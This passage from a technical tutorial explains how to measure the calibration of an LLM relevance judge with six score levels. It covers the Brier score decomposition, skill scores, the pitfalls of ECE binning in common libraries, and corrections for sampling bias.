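The mix splits once more. The variance of all the outcomes together is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. It equals the average variance within the levels plus the variance of the levels' hit rates around the base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out this step for scores that take a finite number of values. Rearranging it gives the three-part form that Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, introduced:

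Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

With *w* for the share of queries at each level:

- reliability = Σ *w*(*p* − *q*)²
- resolution = Σ *w*(*q* − *b*)²
- uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)

For the running example, this is 0.01687 − 0.08047 + 0.25000 = 0.18640.

Reliability measures error, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Its square root, 0.13 here, is a typical gap between a level's score and its hit rate. Resolution measures how far the levels' hit rates are from the base rate, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the judge can't affect it.

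Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a way to interpret the terms without the algebra. Replacing every score with its level's hit rate lowers the Brier score from 0.18640 to 0.16953, and the difference is the reliability. Replacing every score with the base rate instead gives a Brier score of 0.25000, which is the uncertainty. The resolution is 0.25000 minus 0.16953.

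Changing the numbers attached to the levels changes only the reliability term, as long as no two levels share a number. With the midpoint values from the previous section (1/12 up to 11/12), reliability would fall from 0.0169 to 0.0061 and the Brier score to 0.1756, while resolution would stay at 0.0805. Resolution would be the same even if a bug reversed the scale, turning every 5 into a 0, although the Brier score would rise to 0.6216. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes the extreme case, in which a classifier that is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution. It is therefore worth checking that the hit rate rises with the score before treating high resolution as a good result.

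### Why bins break the sum

The split is exact when every group contains a single stated value, as when a judge uses six grades and each grade is its own group. When scores take hundreds of values, analysts usually put nearby scores into bins and use each bin's average score as *p*. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score unless you also add the variance of the scores and subtract twice the covariance between scores and outcomes, both measured within bins.

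Suppose we group the levels in the running example into low (0 and 1), middle (2 and 3) and high (4 and 5) bins. Reliability is now 0.01355 and resolution 0.07820, and combining them with uncertainty gives 0.18535 instead of the Brier score of 0.18640. The within-bin variance of 0.00943 minus the covariance term of 0.00837 accounts for the difference, up to rounding. That difference is tiny, but reliability falls by about a fifth, from 0.0169 to 0.0136. In the high bin, a level that is 4 points too low partly cancels one that is 12 points too high, so the judge looks better calibrated than it is.

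The mismatch can be much larger. Stephenson and colleagues used 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. With very few bins, the three terms combined overshot the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25%. Stephenson and colleagues add the leftover to resolution, arguing that recalibration can't easily remove it, while Siegert's score differences put it into reliability. Two papers that bin scores may therefore report different reliability for the same data.

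### Skill against the base rate

A Brier score of 0.1864 means little without a comparison. The usual one is with a forecaster who states the base rate for every query, whose Brier score is exactly the uncertainty term. The Brier skill score is

skill = 1 − Brier score / [*b*(1 − *b*)]

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for always stating the base rate, and negative for anything worse than that. The judge in the running example has a skill of 1 − 0.1864/0.2500 = 0.254. Relabelling each level with its own hit rate would raise the skill to 0.322, the highest these six levels can reach on this data. Relabelling a deployed judge needs more care, since hit rates from one sample may not carry over to the next.

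The comparison slightly disadvantages the judge, because the base-rate forecast is calculated from the test set's own hit rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson add that estimating the base rate from the same sample makes the skill score technically improper, although the problem disappears as the sample grows and is probably negligible with 1,000 queries.

It is easy to produce negative skill by accident. If the judge reads five passages but the evaluator counts hits in the top 20, as in the second count in the previous section, the judge's Brier score rises to 0.2558 and the base-rate forecaster's falls to 0.2334. Skill drops from 0.254 to −0.096, so the judge looks worse than the base-rate forecaster only because the same scores were checked against the wrong outcome.

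Raw Brier scores from data with different base rates cannot be ranked. On a collection where 90% of searches succeed, a judge that gives 0.9 to everything without reading the passages has a Brier score of 0.09, half that of the running example. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions of osteoporosis that were all 0.1 above the true probabilities scored better (0.064) than predictions of smoking that exactly matched them (0.168). In the data, 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked.

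In the confidence benchmark from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and a human volunteer had nearly the same Brier score, 0.103 and 0.105, on the same 200 questions. But the outcome was whether each had answered correctly, and the model was right 82.7% of the time and the human 70.5%. Measured against their own base rates, the model's skill was about 0.28 and the human's about 0.50, so the human's confidence carried more information about which answers were right. A retrieval team faces the same problem when it compares one judge on two retrievers, because the better retriever has the higher base rate.

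Dividing by the uncertainty doesn't make every comparison fair, because some sets of queries are harder to predict than others with the same base rate. In two of Hoessly's simulations, the base rate was 50%. Predictions that exactly matched the true probabilities scored 0.200 when those probabilities clustered near 0.5. Predictions with errors of up to 0.2 got a better score, 0.179, when the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

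Two judges that grade the same retrieved passages have the same hits, so we can compare their raw Brier scores directly. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on prediction markets, takes the difference in squared error between two models on each market and averages these differences. It uses only markets that both models forecast, because filling in missing forecasts with 0, 0.5 or the model's average would bias the result, each in a different direction.

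### What six levels cannot separate

Relabelling can lower the running example's Brier score to 0.1695 at best, because it gives every case at a level the same value and so can't separate, for example, the 176 hits at level 5 from the 24 misses. The remaining score is the variance of the outcomes within each level, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives as uncertainty minus resolution.

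The largest share, 48 of the 169.53 points, comes from level 0. A finer rubric might divide that level's 300 queries into 100 with "related but incomplete" passages, of which 50 were hits, and 200 with irrelevant passages, of which 10 were hits. If each group were labelled with its own hit rate, the within-level error would fall from 48 to 34.5, and the Brier score from 0.1695 to 0.1560. This reduction is nearly as large as the one from perfectly relabelling all six original levels.

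A finer scale helps only if the new levels have different hit rates. If the judge had split the 300 queries at random, both groups would have a hit rate near 0.2 and the gain would be close to zero. The gain would rarely be exactly zero in a sample, since the standard decomposition terms are biased estimates of their large-sample values (Ferro and Fricker, 2012, *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*).

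Zero isn't a sensible target either. If the true chances of a hit were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a judge that reported each one exactly would still have a Brier score of about 0.167. Hoessly treats a score of 0 as a likely sign of overfitting or error. In a retrieval test, it might mean the gold labels leaked into the prompt.

### Three confidence signals on 842 questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three ways to estimate whether a model's answer is right. For the first, verbal confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The researchers converted these labels to probabilities and recalibrated them separately for each combination of model and question set. The second was a probe that read the model's internal state before the model answered. The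 third was consensus, the agreement among ten sampled answers. All three were available for 842 test questions on facts and mathematics, of which the models answered 28.15% correctly.

The skill column below uses that base rate, which gives an uncertainty of 0.2023. The other columns are the published values, with ECE, reliability and resolution calculated using ten bins.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
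|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 | 0.15 |
| Internal probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 | 0.25 |
| Consensus | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 | 0.28 |

Verbal confidence has the lower ECE, but consensus has the lower Brier score because it gains 0.032 on resolution and loses only 0.006 on reliability. Verbal confidence kept its ECE low by staying near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 0.5. Consensus's weaker reliability is also easier to correct than verbal confidence's weaker resolution. If the reliability term were zero for both, consensus would have a Brier score of about 0.138 and verbal confidence about 0.170.

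These signals rated answers, not retrieved passages, and all the models were Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. The 842 questions come from only 10 of the study's 30 combinations. Since verbal confidence was recalibrated within each combination, part of its resolution probably reflects the difference between easy and hard question sets, which would make it even weaker at sorting questions within a set. Consensus also takes about ten times as much compute. Because of binning, the three terms for verbal confidence add up to 0.1724, not 0.1713.

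The same pattern also appears outside language models. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods that turn large ensembles of decision trees into short, readable rules. DFT, the method with the lowest ECE, had an average predicted probability of 0.723 and was right 71.7% of the time. RCProb had an average of 0.910 and was right 86.1% of the time. DFT's average probability was closer to its accuracy, but its Brier score was much worse.

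Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that ECE and the other calibration measures in use before their own share this weakness. Replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In the running example, a judge that gave every query 0.45 would have a reliability term of 0.0027, against 0.0169 for the real judge. Its resolution would be zero and its Brier score 0.2527.

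### Does the Brier score mix two things?

Critics of the Brier score usually object that it measures more than calibration. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* that it may conflate calibration with accuracy, so they report it alongside ECE. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) argues that the score is of limited use for measuring calibration error because a complex model can reach a low score through high accuracy alone.

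The complaint is correct about the single overall Brier score. The two ten-query judges from the first section each had six hits. The judge that gave 0.6 to everything has a Brier score of 0.24. The judge that gave 0.3 to the hits and 0.2 to the misses has 0.31, so it ranks worse even though it separated hits from misses perfectly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe a lower Brier score as better calibration, which is true of these two judges. It would be false if the second judge had given 0.7 to the hits and 0.3 to the misses. Its Brier score would then be 0.09, much lower than the constant judge's, but its scores would be 30 points away from the hit rates at both levels, while the constant judge's score would match its hit rate exactly.

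The decomposition addresses the complaint by reporting calibration error and resolution separately. The constant judge's Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the score for the judge that gives 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.31 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.31. By squared error, the constant judge is the better choice for a team that must use the scores as they are. If the team has labelled queries, it should choose the other judge and remap its scores to match the observed outcomes, which would bring its Brier score to zero on these ten queries. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation for 12 language models that rated their own answers from 1 to 10. It plots calibration error on one axis and resolution on the other, so a rating that does well on only one of them is easy to spot.

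The separate terms of the Brier score are also averages over all the queries. In the running example, level 0 contributes 12 of the 16.87 points of calibration error because it has the widest gap and the most queries, while level 5 contributes 2.88. A system that answers only when the judge gives a 5 is fully exposed to the level 5 error and unaffected by the error at level 0.

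## Expected calibration error when scores take few values

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It is the average gap between score and hit rate, weighted by how many queries each gap affects, so an ECE of 0.11 means that stated and observed rates are 11 percentage points apart on average. The usual formula first sorts the queries into bins by score:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |*p*ₘ − *q*ₘ|

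Here bin *m* has *n*ₘ of the *n* queries, *p*ₘ is their average score and *q*ₘ is their hit rate.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used expected calibration error (ECE) as their main test of image and text classifiers, and credited it to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht. The score was the probability that a network gave to its chosen label, and the outcome was whether the label was right. Such a probability can take any value, so a test set rarely contains the same one twice, which is too few examples to compute a hit rate for a value such as 0.7312. Guo and colleagues therefore pooled nearby values in bins of equal width. An LLM judge with six grades doesn't have this problem, but common ECE software still bins its scores.

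### One group for each score level

By-level ECE uses the same formula but treats each score level as its own group. In the table for the running example, a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence.

| Judge score | Normalised score | Hit rate | Queries | Score minus hit rate | Absolute gap × queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 300 | −0.20 | 60 |
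| 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 150 | −0.10 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 100 | +0.05 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 150 | −0.04 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 200 | +0.12 | 24 |
| All | 0.45 (mean) | 0.502 | 1,000 | −0.052 | 110 |

Dividing 110 by 1,000 gives a by-level ECE of 0.110. Level 0 accounts for 55% of this ECE and 71% of the reliability term in the Brier score. The second share is larger because squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

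Researchers who study human forecasters group predictions in the same way. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* groups an expert's forecasts of 0.8 together and treats them as perfectly calibrated if four out of five of the predicted events happened.

### Continuous scores need an assumption

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 queries 1,000 different scores, all very close to 0.5, and half the queries are hits. The judge may be well calibrated, with each query having about an even chance of being a hit. Or the true hit rate at each score may be either 0 or 1, in no particular pattern, so that every query scored 0.5001 would be a hit and every query scored 0.5002 would be a miss. Every score would then be off by about 0.5. Because each score occurs only once, the data would look the same in both cases.

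This is why no method can estimate ECE for continuous scores without further assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, quantify this for the squared form of ECE. If the scores can take any value in an interval around *c*, then for every estimator there is some data source on which its average result is off by at least *c*(1 − *c*)/2, however large the sample. At *c* = 0.5 this is 0.125. In the two situations above, squared ECE is close to 0 in one and 0.25 in the other, so a single estimate must be at least 0.125 away from one of them.

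Binning works only if the hit rate changes smoothly with the score, which nobody can verify in practice (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*). The same paper shows that, for any set of bins, a continuous score can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. Real hit rates probably don't jump around as much as in that example, so binned ECE is often a reasonable approximation, but how close it is remains unknown.

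This assumption is unnecessary for a judge with six levels, because queries with the same score already form groups and don't have to be binned. The 150 queries at level 4 all have a score of exactly 0.8, so the share of hits among them estimates the hit rate at that score. The estimate improves as the sample grows, provided the sample is random. Chance still inflates the measured ECE in small samples, which the next section covers.

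For the finer scores described earlier, such as an average of grades weighted by token probabilities, Chatterjee and Barber offer an alternative to binning. Their method sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus score) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. If the scores are calibrated, the products average out to zero. If a stretch of scores is too high or too low, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. On average, this measure never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it is much lower only if the hit rate is very erratic.

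### Merging levels hides errors

Putting two levels in one bin can lower the ECE but never raise it. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel, as they do in the reliability term of the Brier score, while gaps in the same direction leave the ECE unchanged. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result that binning a score never increases its calibration error.

Take five bins of equal width on the running example. A score of 0.8 lies exactly on the edge between two bins, so the result depends on which bin includes the edge:

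- If each bin includes its lower edge, levels 4 and 5 share the top bin. Level 4 is too low by a total of 6 and level 5 too high by 24, which leaves 18 instead of 30. The ECE is 0.098.
- If each bin includes its upper edge, levels 0 and 1 share the bottom bin. Both are too low, so nothing cancels and the ECE stays at 0.110.

With a single bin for everything, the ECE is 0.052.

Kumar and colleagues found the same effect on real data. They recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

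### ECE is at least the gap between the means

The single-bin result is useful because it gives a lower bound. With *w* for the share of queries at each level, *p* for the score and *q* for the hit rate, the signed gaps add up to the mean score minus the base rate:

Σ *w*(*p* − *q*) = mean score − base rate

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|mean score − base rate| ≤ Σ *w*|*p* − *q*| = ECE

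The two sides are equal only when no level is overconfident while another is underconfident. The proof works for any bins, as long as every query is in exactly one. In the running example, the mean score is 0.45 and the base rate is 0.502, so a correctly computed ECE must be at least 0.052.

This lets readers check a published result without the raw data. If a paper gives a mean score of 0.70, a base rate of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10, at least one of these numbers is wrong, or they describe different sets of queries.

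### Scores that sit on bin edges

Dividing a whole-number grade from 0 to 5 by five gives 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Each of these scores is a bin edge when the number of equal-width bins is a multiple of five, as the default usually is. The default is five in scikit-learn's *calibration.py* for its calibration curve, 15 in TorchMetrics according to Lightning AI's *calibration error* page, 20 in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece*, and 50 in MAPIE.

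The software determines which bin gets an edge value. By default, a bin in PyTorch's *torch.bucketize* includes its upper edge, which is the opposite of a similar NumPy function, according to the PyTorch documentation. Replacing one function with the other and keeping the default settings would change the five-bin ECE of the running example from 0.110 to 0.098.

Rounding can also move a level into a different bin. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, and in standard double precision 3 ÷ 5 gives 0.6 but 3 × 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001. Suppose a program uses five bins that include their upper edges, with the edges typed in as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If it normalises the grades by dividing by five, the ECE is 0.110. If it multiplies them by 0.2 instead, level 3 moves up into the same bin as level 4, their totals of +5 and −6 partly cancel, and the ECE falls to 0.100 on the same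 data.

This has happened in published software. In *for BinaryCalibrationError the n_bins needs to be 1 less than actual*, TorchMetrics user mshergad reported that the library's results didn't match a manual calculation. The discussion includes 12 predictions for which TorchMetrics gave an ECE of 0.473 with 99 bins and 0.418 with 100. Another library gave 0.473 both times, which is also the by-level ECE. The TorchMetrics results differed because it stored the bin edges with less precision than the predictions. Putting the predictions of 0.33 and 0.34 in the same bin would produce exactly this difference, since one was a miss and the other a hit and their errors partly cancel. The developers fixed the bug by giving the edges the same precision as the predictions.

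When the number of bins is a multiple of five and at least ten, the six levels are at least two bins apart, so moving one across an edge does no harm. But the problem returns on finer scales, such as grades from 0 to 20 with 20 bins. The simplest way to avoid it is to group queries by the raw whole-number grade and normalise afterwards.

### Queries with a score of exactly zero

Guo and colleagues define each bin to include its upper edge but not its lower edge, so the lowest bin leaves out a score of exactly 0. This was harmless for their classifiers, because the most likely of *K* labels always has a probability of at least 1/*K*. But an LLM judge can give a score of 0, and the judge in the running example does so 300 times.

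Microsoft's *Source code for InnerEye.ML.models.losses.ece*, part of a medical imaging toolkit, follows the same definition. It puts a case in a bin only if the case's confidence is above the bin's lower edge, and it weights each bin by its share of all cases, including any that are in no bin. This isn't a bug for classifiers, which the code is meant for. But someone who copied its loop to evaluate the judge in the running example would lose the 300 queries at level 0, the worst-calibrated level, without an error message, and would get an ECE of 0.050 instead of 0.110. They could detect the mistake because 0.050 is below the lower bound on the ECE, which is the 0.052 gap between the mean score and the base rate.

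Other programs correctly keep zero in the lowest bin, including scikit-learn, LM-Polygraph and the code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026). That tutorial points out that some recalibration methods output exactly 0 or 1.

LM-Polygraph can give a wrong ECE for a different reason. It takes an uncertainty score, where higher means less sure, and reverses the sign to get a confidence. A judge score entered as a positive number becomes negative, so every level except 0 falls outside the bins. With the default settings, the running example would have an ECE of 0.060, all of it from level 0. This is above the lower bound, so checking against that bound wouldn't catch the mistake, but a test on a small data set with a known answer would.

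### Tied scores in equal-count bins

Some analysts prefer bins that each contain the same number of cases. *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Sakai, 2024) describes sorting the cases by score and then cutting the list into equal parts. This works well enough for continuous scores. With six levels, the cuts fall in the middle of long runs of equal scores, so the result depends on the order of the tied cases.

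If we split the running example into five bins of 200, the first bin gets 200 of the queries at level 0 and the second gets the other 100. If the order within each level is random, the ECE is usually about 0.10. If the file lists hits before misses within each level, perhaps because someone joined a file of hits to a file of misses, the ECE is 0.138. Listing misses first gives 0.100, and the worst possible order gives 0.178.

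Two of these values are above the by-level ECE of 0.110, although merging levels can never raise the ECE. This can happen because the bins no longer depend on the score alone. When the order of ties is related to the outcome, the bins separate hits from misses at the same score, which creates spurious gaps between confidence and hit rate.

Ties also affect an example in Sakai's paper. Nine answers have confidences of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, three of each, and the ECE is 0.178. Sakai then raises the confidence of one wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.6, which should make the ECE worse, but it improves to 0.156. Four answers are now tied at 0.6, and the raised answer happens to stay in the lowest bin. If one of the two correct answers at 0.6 took its place, the ECE would be 0.333. By-level ECE doesn't depend on how ties are split between bins, and it rises from 0.178 to 0.244. Sakai's broader complaint,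 that ECE can improve when confidence in a wrong answer rises, is still correct, and an example appears below.

scikit-learn avoids splitting ties by using percentiles of the scores as bin edges. On the running example, its five "quantile" bins would have 300, 150, 200, 150 and 200 queries. The ECE from these bins is 0.110, but only because the two levels that share a bin are 2 and 3, and level 2 has no error to cancel.

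### Empty bins

Ten bins over six levels leave at least four bins empty. Empty bins add nothing to the ECE, but a reader may take "ten bins" to mean that the evaluation tested calibration at ten points. scikit-learn's `calibration_curve` drops empty bins and returns the mean score and hit rate of the others, but not the number of cases in each, which is needed to weight the gaps when computing the ECE by hand. A simple average of the six gaps is 0.085, which is too low because it gives the 300 queries at level 0 the same weight as the 100 at level 2.

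Dai and Wang argue that ECE becomes unreliable when a model concentrates its confidence on a few values, because most bins are then sparse or empty. They seem to have the cause wrong. A score with few values is the easiest kind to test, and the problems they describe come from binning it.

### How much the choice of bins changes real results

Dai and Wang measured the effect for two of their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

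| Model and confidence scale | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.2, 0 to 20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 |

The paper puts the difference in ECE between 10 and 20 bins at up to about 13% for GPT-5.2 on the 0-to-100 scale, but the values in its table differ by 24%, and by 26% for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Switching to ten bins with equal counts lowered the ECE instead. On the same scale, it fell by about a third or more, to 0.051 for GPT-5.2 and 0.078 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, with the same answers and confidences.

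ECE rose from 10 to 20 bins because errors that had cancelled within the wider bins no longer did. The rise is not random instability, since each of the 20 bins lies inside one of the 10, and splitting a bin this way cannot lower ECE. GPT-5.2 gave only 23 different confidence values on this test, so by-level ECE could have been computed. It would have been at least 0.102, although some of that would be noise from rarely used values. Dai and Wang's main comparison still holds, since the 0-to-20 scale had the lowest ECE and the 0-to-100 scale the highest at all three bin counts.

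Khan and Misri tested five binning rules on Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. They divided 1,065 synthetic questions into four groups by question type and number of options, then averaged the ECE over the groups. The table compares the original confidences with those recalibrated by temperature scaling and by isotonic regression, both fitted separately to each group.

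| Confidences | 5 bins, equal width | 10 bins, equal width | 15 bins, equal width | 20 bins, equal width | 10 bins, equal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.105 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, with temperature scaling best and the original confidences worst. But the size of the improvement depends on the binning rule: temperature scaling cuts the error by 51% with five bins, 42% with 20 and 35% with ten equal-count bins. Khan and Misri also cite earlier work in which the binning rule changed which method was best, so the order could change when methods are close. Khan and Misri had to use bins because Laya's probabilities are continuous. A team whose judge gives scores from 0 to 5 can avoid choosing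 a binning rule.

### What by-level ECE still cannot tell

By-level ECE depends on the probability assigned to each grade. Replacing score/5 with the earlier midpoint convention, (score + 0.5)/6, lowers the ECE from 0.110 to 0.068, although the judge's grades are the same. The gap at level 0 shrinks from 20 points to about 12, but the gap at level 4 grows from 4 points to 9. A grade of 4 now maps to 0.75, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would reject those queries even though 84% of them are hits.

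A constant judge can still look perfect: giving every query the base rate, 0.502, would bring the ECE to exactly zero.

The ECE can even fall when the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge scored 50 of the misses at level 0 as 1 instead. Level 0 would still contribute 60 to the total, because it would still have 60 hits. Level 1 would now have 200 queries and 45 hits, a hit rate of 0.225, so its contribution would fall from 15 to 5. The ECE would improve from 0.110 to 0.100, even though the only change was higher scores for 50 failed searches. The Brier score would correctly get worse, from 0.1864 to 0.1884.

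Opposite errors can also cancel within a level. Level 2 of the running example has a gap of zero, with 40 hits in 100 queries. Suppose 50 of those queries are short factual questions, with 30 hits, and the other 50 are questions about dates, with 10 hits. The judge's confidence would be 20 points too low for the first kind and 20 points too high for the second, but by-level ECE would include neither error. Computing the gap separately for the two kinds at this level would raise the total ECE from 0.110 to 0.130.

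Khan and Misri found this kind of cancellation in Laya. The ECE over all 1,065 questions was 0.073, but confidence was about 22 points too high on the 270 questions with 11 or more options and about 5 points too low on the 681 questions with three to five options. The average ECE over the four groups was 0.143, nearly twice the pooled figure. About half of that increase comes from weighting the groups equally, even though one has only 25 questions. Weighting them by size gives about 0.107, which is still much higher than 0.073. A retrieval team could make the same check for single-passage and multi-passage questions, or for different document collections.

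### Does a six-level scale limit the ECE?

A judge with only six levels can still be well calibrated, even though it can't give a score of 0.73. Suppose it computes a perfectly calibrated probability for each query and rounds it to the nearest of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Rounding changes a probability by at most half a step, or 0.1. The gap at each level is the average of these changes, so neither the gap nor the ECE can exceed 0.1.

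The gap is often much smaller because rounding up and rounding down cancel. Probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5 all become 0.4, which is also their average, so level 2 would have no gap. Only the two end levels can't balance out, since nothing lies below 0 or above 1. If the true probabilities were spread evenly over the whole range, the ECE would be 0.010. The gap is largest when nearly every query in a collection has the same chance of a hit and that chance lies midway between two levels. If it were 0.9 for every query, grades of 4 and 5 would both be 10 points off.

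The running example's gaps of 0.20 at level 0 and 0.12 at level 5 are larger than rounding a calibrated probability could produce.

Even the worst-case limit on ECE comes from dividing the grades by five, not from having only six levels. Replacing each grade with the hit rate at that level reduces by-level ECE to zero on the same data, however few levels there are. Having few levels instead limits how low the Brier score can go, as explained earlier.

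### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is a table of levels, with the number of queries and hits at each grade. For a 0-to-5 judge the table has only 12 numbers, and a reader can use them to compute by-level ECE, the Brier score, or either measure under a different convention. The report should also state the rule for turning grades into probabilities. If the score takes too many values for such a table, the report should give the number of bins, the rule for bin edges, the treatment of exact zeros, and ideally the results for more than one number of bins.

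By-level ECE and the signed gap (mean score minus base rate) are enough to summarize calibration alongside the table. For the running example they are 0.110 and −0.052. Half their sum, 0.029, is the part of the ECE that comes from the overconfident levels, 3 and 5. The other 0.081 comes from the underconfident levels, 0, 1 and 4. The signed gap shows that the judge is underconfident overall, which the ECE can't show, but it is only about half the size of the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel.

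## How much of the measured error is chance

The running example's by-level ECE of 0.110 comes from one sample of 1,000 queries. Another 1,000 queries from the same system would give a slightly different value. On average, values from samples of this size would be higher than the judge's true ECE, which is the value an unlimited number of queries would give.

### Why a calibrated judge has an ECE above zero

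Suppose a judge gives 0.4 to 100 queries, and each has a 40% chance of being a hit. The sample will contain exactly 40 hits only about one time in 12. With either 36 or 44 hits, the gap between the judge's confidence and the hit rate is 4 points. Signed gaps would average out to zero over many samples, but ECE uses absolute gaps, which can't cancel. Kumar and colleagues give this as the reason the usual formula overestimates the error.

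The size of the effect is easy to estimate. At a level with *n* queries and a true hit rate of *q*, the observed hit rate has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). If its distribution is roughly normal, its average absolute distance from *q* is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors. With *w* for the share of queries at each level, a perfectly calibrated judge therefore has

expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × Σ *w* √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

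The table applies this to a judge that has the same counts as the running example but whose stated probabilities are exactly right (0.20 at the lowest level, 0.30 at the next, and so on).

| Judge score | Queries | True hit rate | Standard error | Expected absolute gap | Gap × queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 3.9 |
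| 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.84 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 3.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.502 | | | 25.1 |

Dividing 25.1 by 1,000 gives an expected ECE of about 0.025 for a judge with no calibration error. With 100 queries in the same proportions, the expected ECE is about 0.08, so measuring 0.08 in a test of that size is no evidence of miscalibration. The expected ECE also rises with the number of confidence levels. If the 1,000 queries were spread evenly over the 21 grades of a 0-to-20 scale, with a similar mix of hits and misses, a calibrated judge would have an expected ECE of about 0.048.

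Chance inflates a gap much less when the gap is real, so subtracting 0.025 from the running example's 0.110 would overcorrect. Level 0 is 20 points off, almost nine standard errors, so chance is about as likely to widen that gap as to narrow it. Nearly all the inflation comes from levels 2, 3 and 4, where the gaps are small. If we treat the observed hit rates as the true ones, the total inflation is about 0.005. With only 100 queries it would be about 0.03, and the same judge would have a measured ECE of about 0.14 on average.

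Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, attribute the same bias to overfitting. Computing ECE amounts to fitting a correction to the test data and measuring how far it moves the scores. The correction fits chance variation in the sample as well as the judge's real errors, so it moves the scores too far.

### Subtracting the bias

The bias is simplest to remove from the reliability term of the Brier score, which uses squared gaps. Sampling noise adds *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* to the expected squared gap at a level, however large the true gap is. We can estimate that amount from the data and subtract it. With *q* now standing for the observed hit rate,

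corrected reliability = Σ *w* [(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1)]

The divisor is *n* − 1 because the observed *q*(1 − *q*) is slightly too small on average. At level 0 of the running example, the squared gap is 0.04 and the correction is 0.16/299, or about 0.0005. Over all six levels, the correction lowers reliability from 0.0169 to 0.0158.

This correction comes from meteorology. Ferro and Fricker showed that the standard decomposition overestimates reliability, underestimates uncertainty and can err in either direction on resolution. They proved that no decomposition can be free of bias. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives their formulas for all three terms. Here, the corrections lower resolution from 0.0805 to 0.0796 and raise uncertainty from 0.2500 to 0.2502. The Brier score stays at 0.1864 because the corrections to the three terms cancel in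 the sum.

Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) points out that the uncorrected terms make recalibration look more promising than it is. Perfect relabelling of the six levels would lower the Brier score to an estimated 0.1706, rather than the 0.1695 that the uncorrected terms give.

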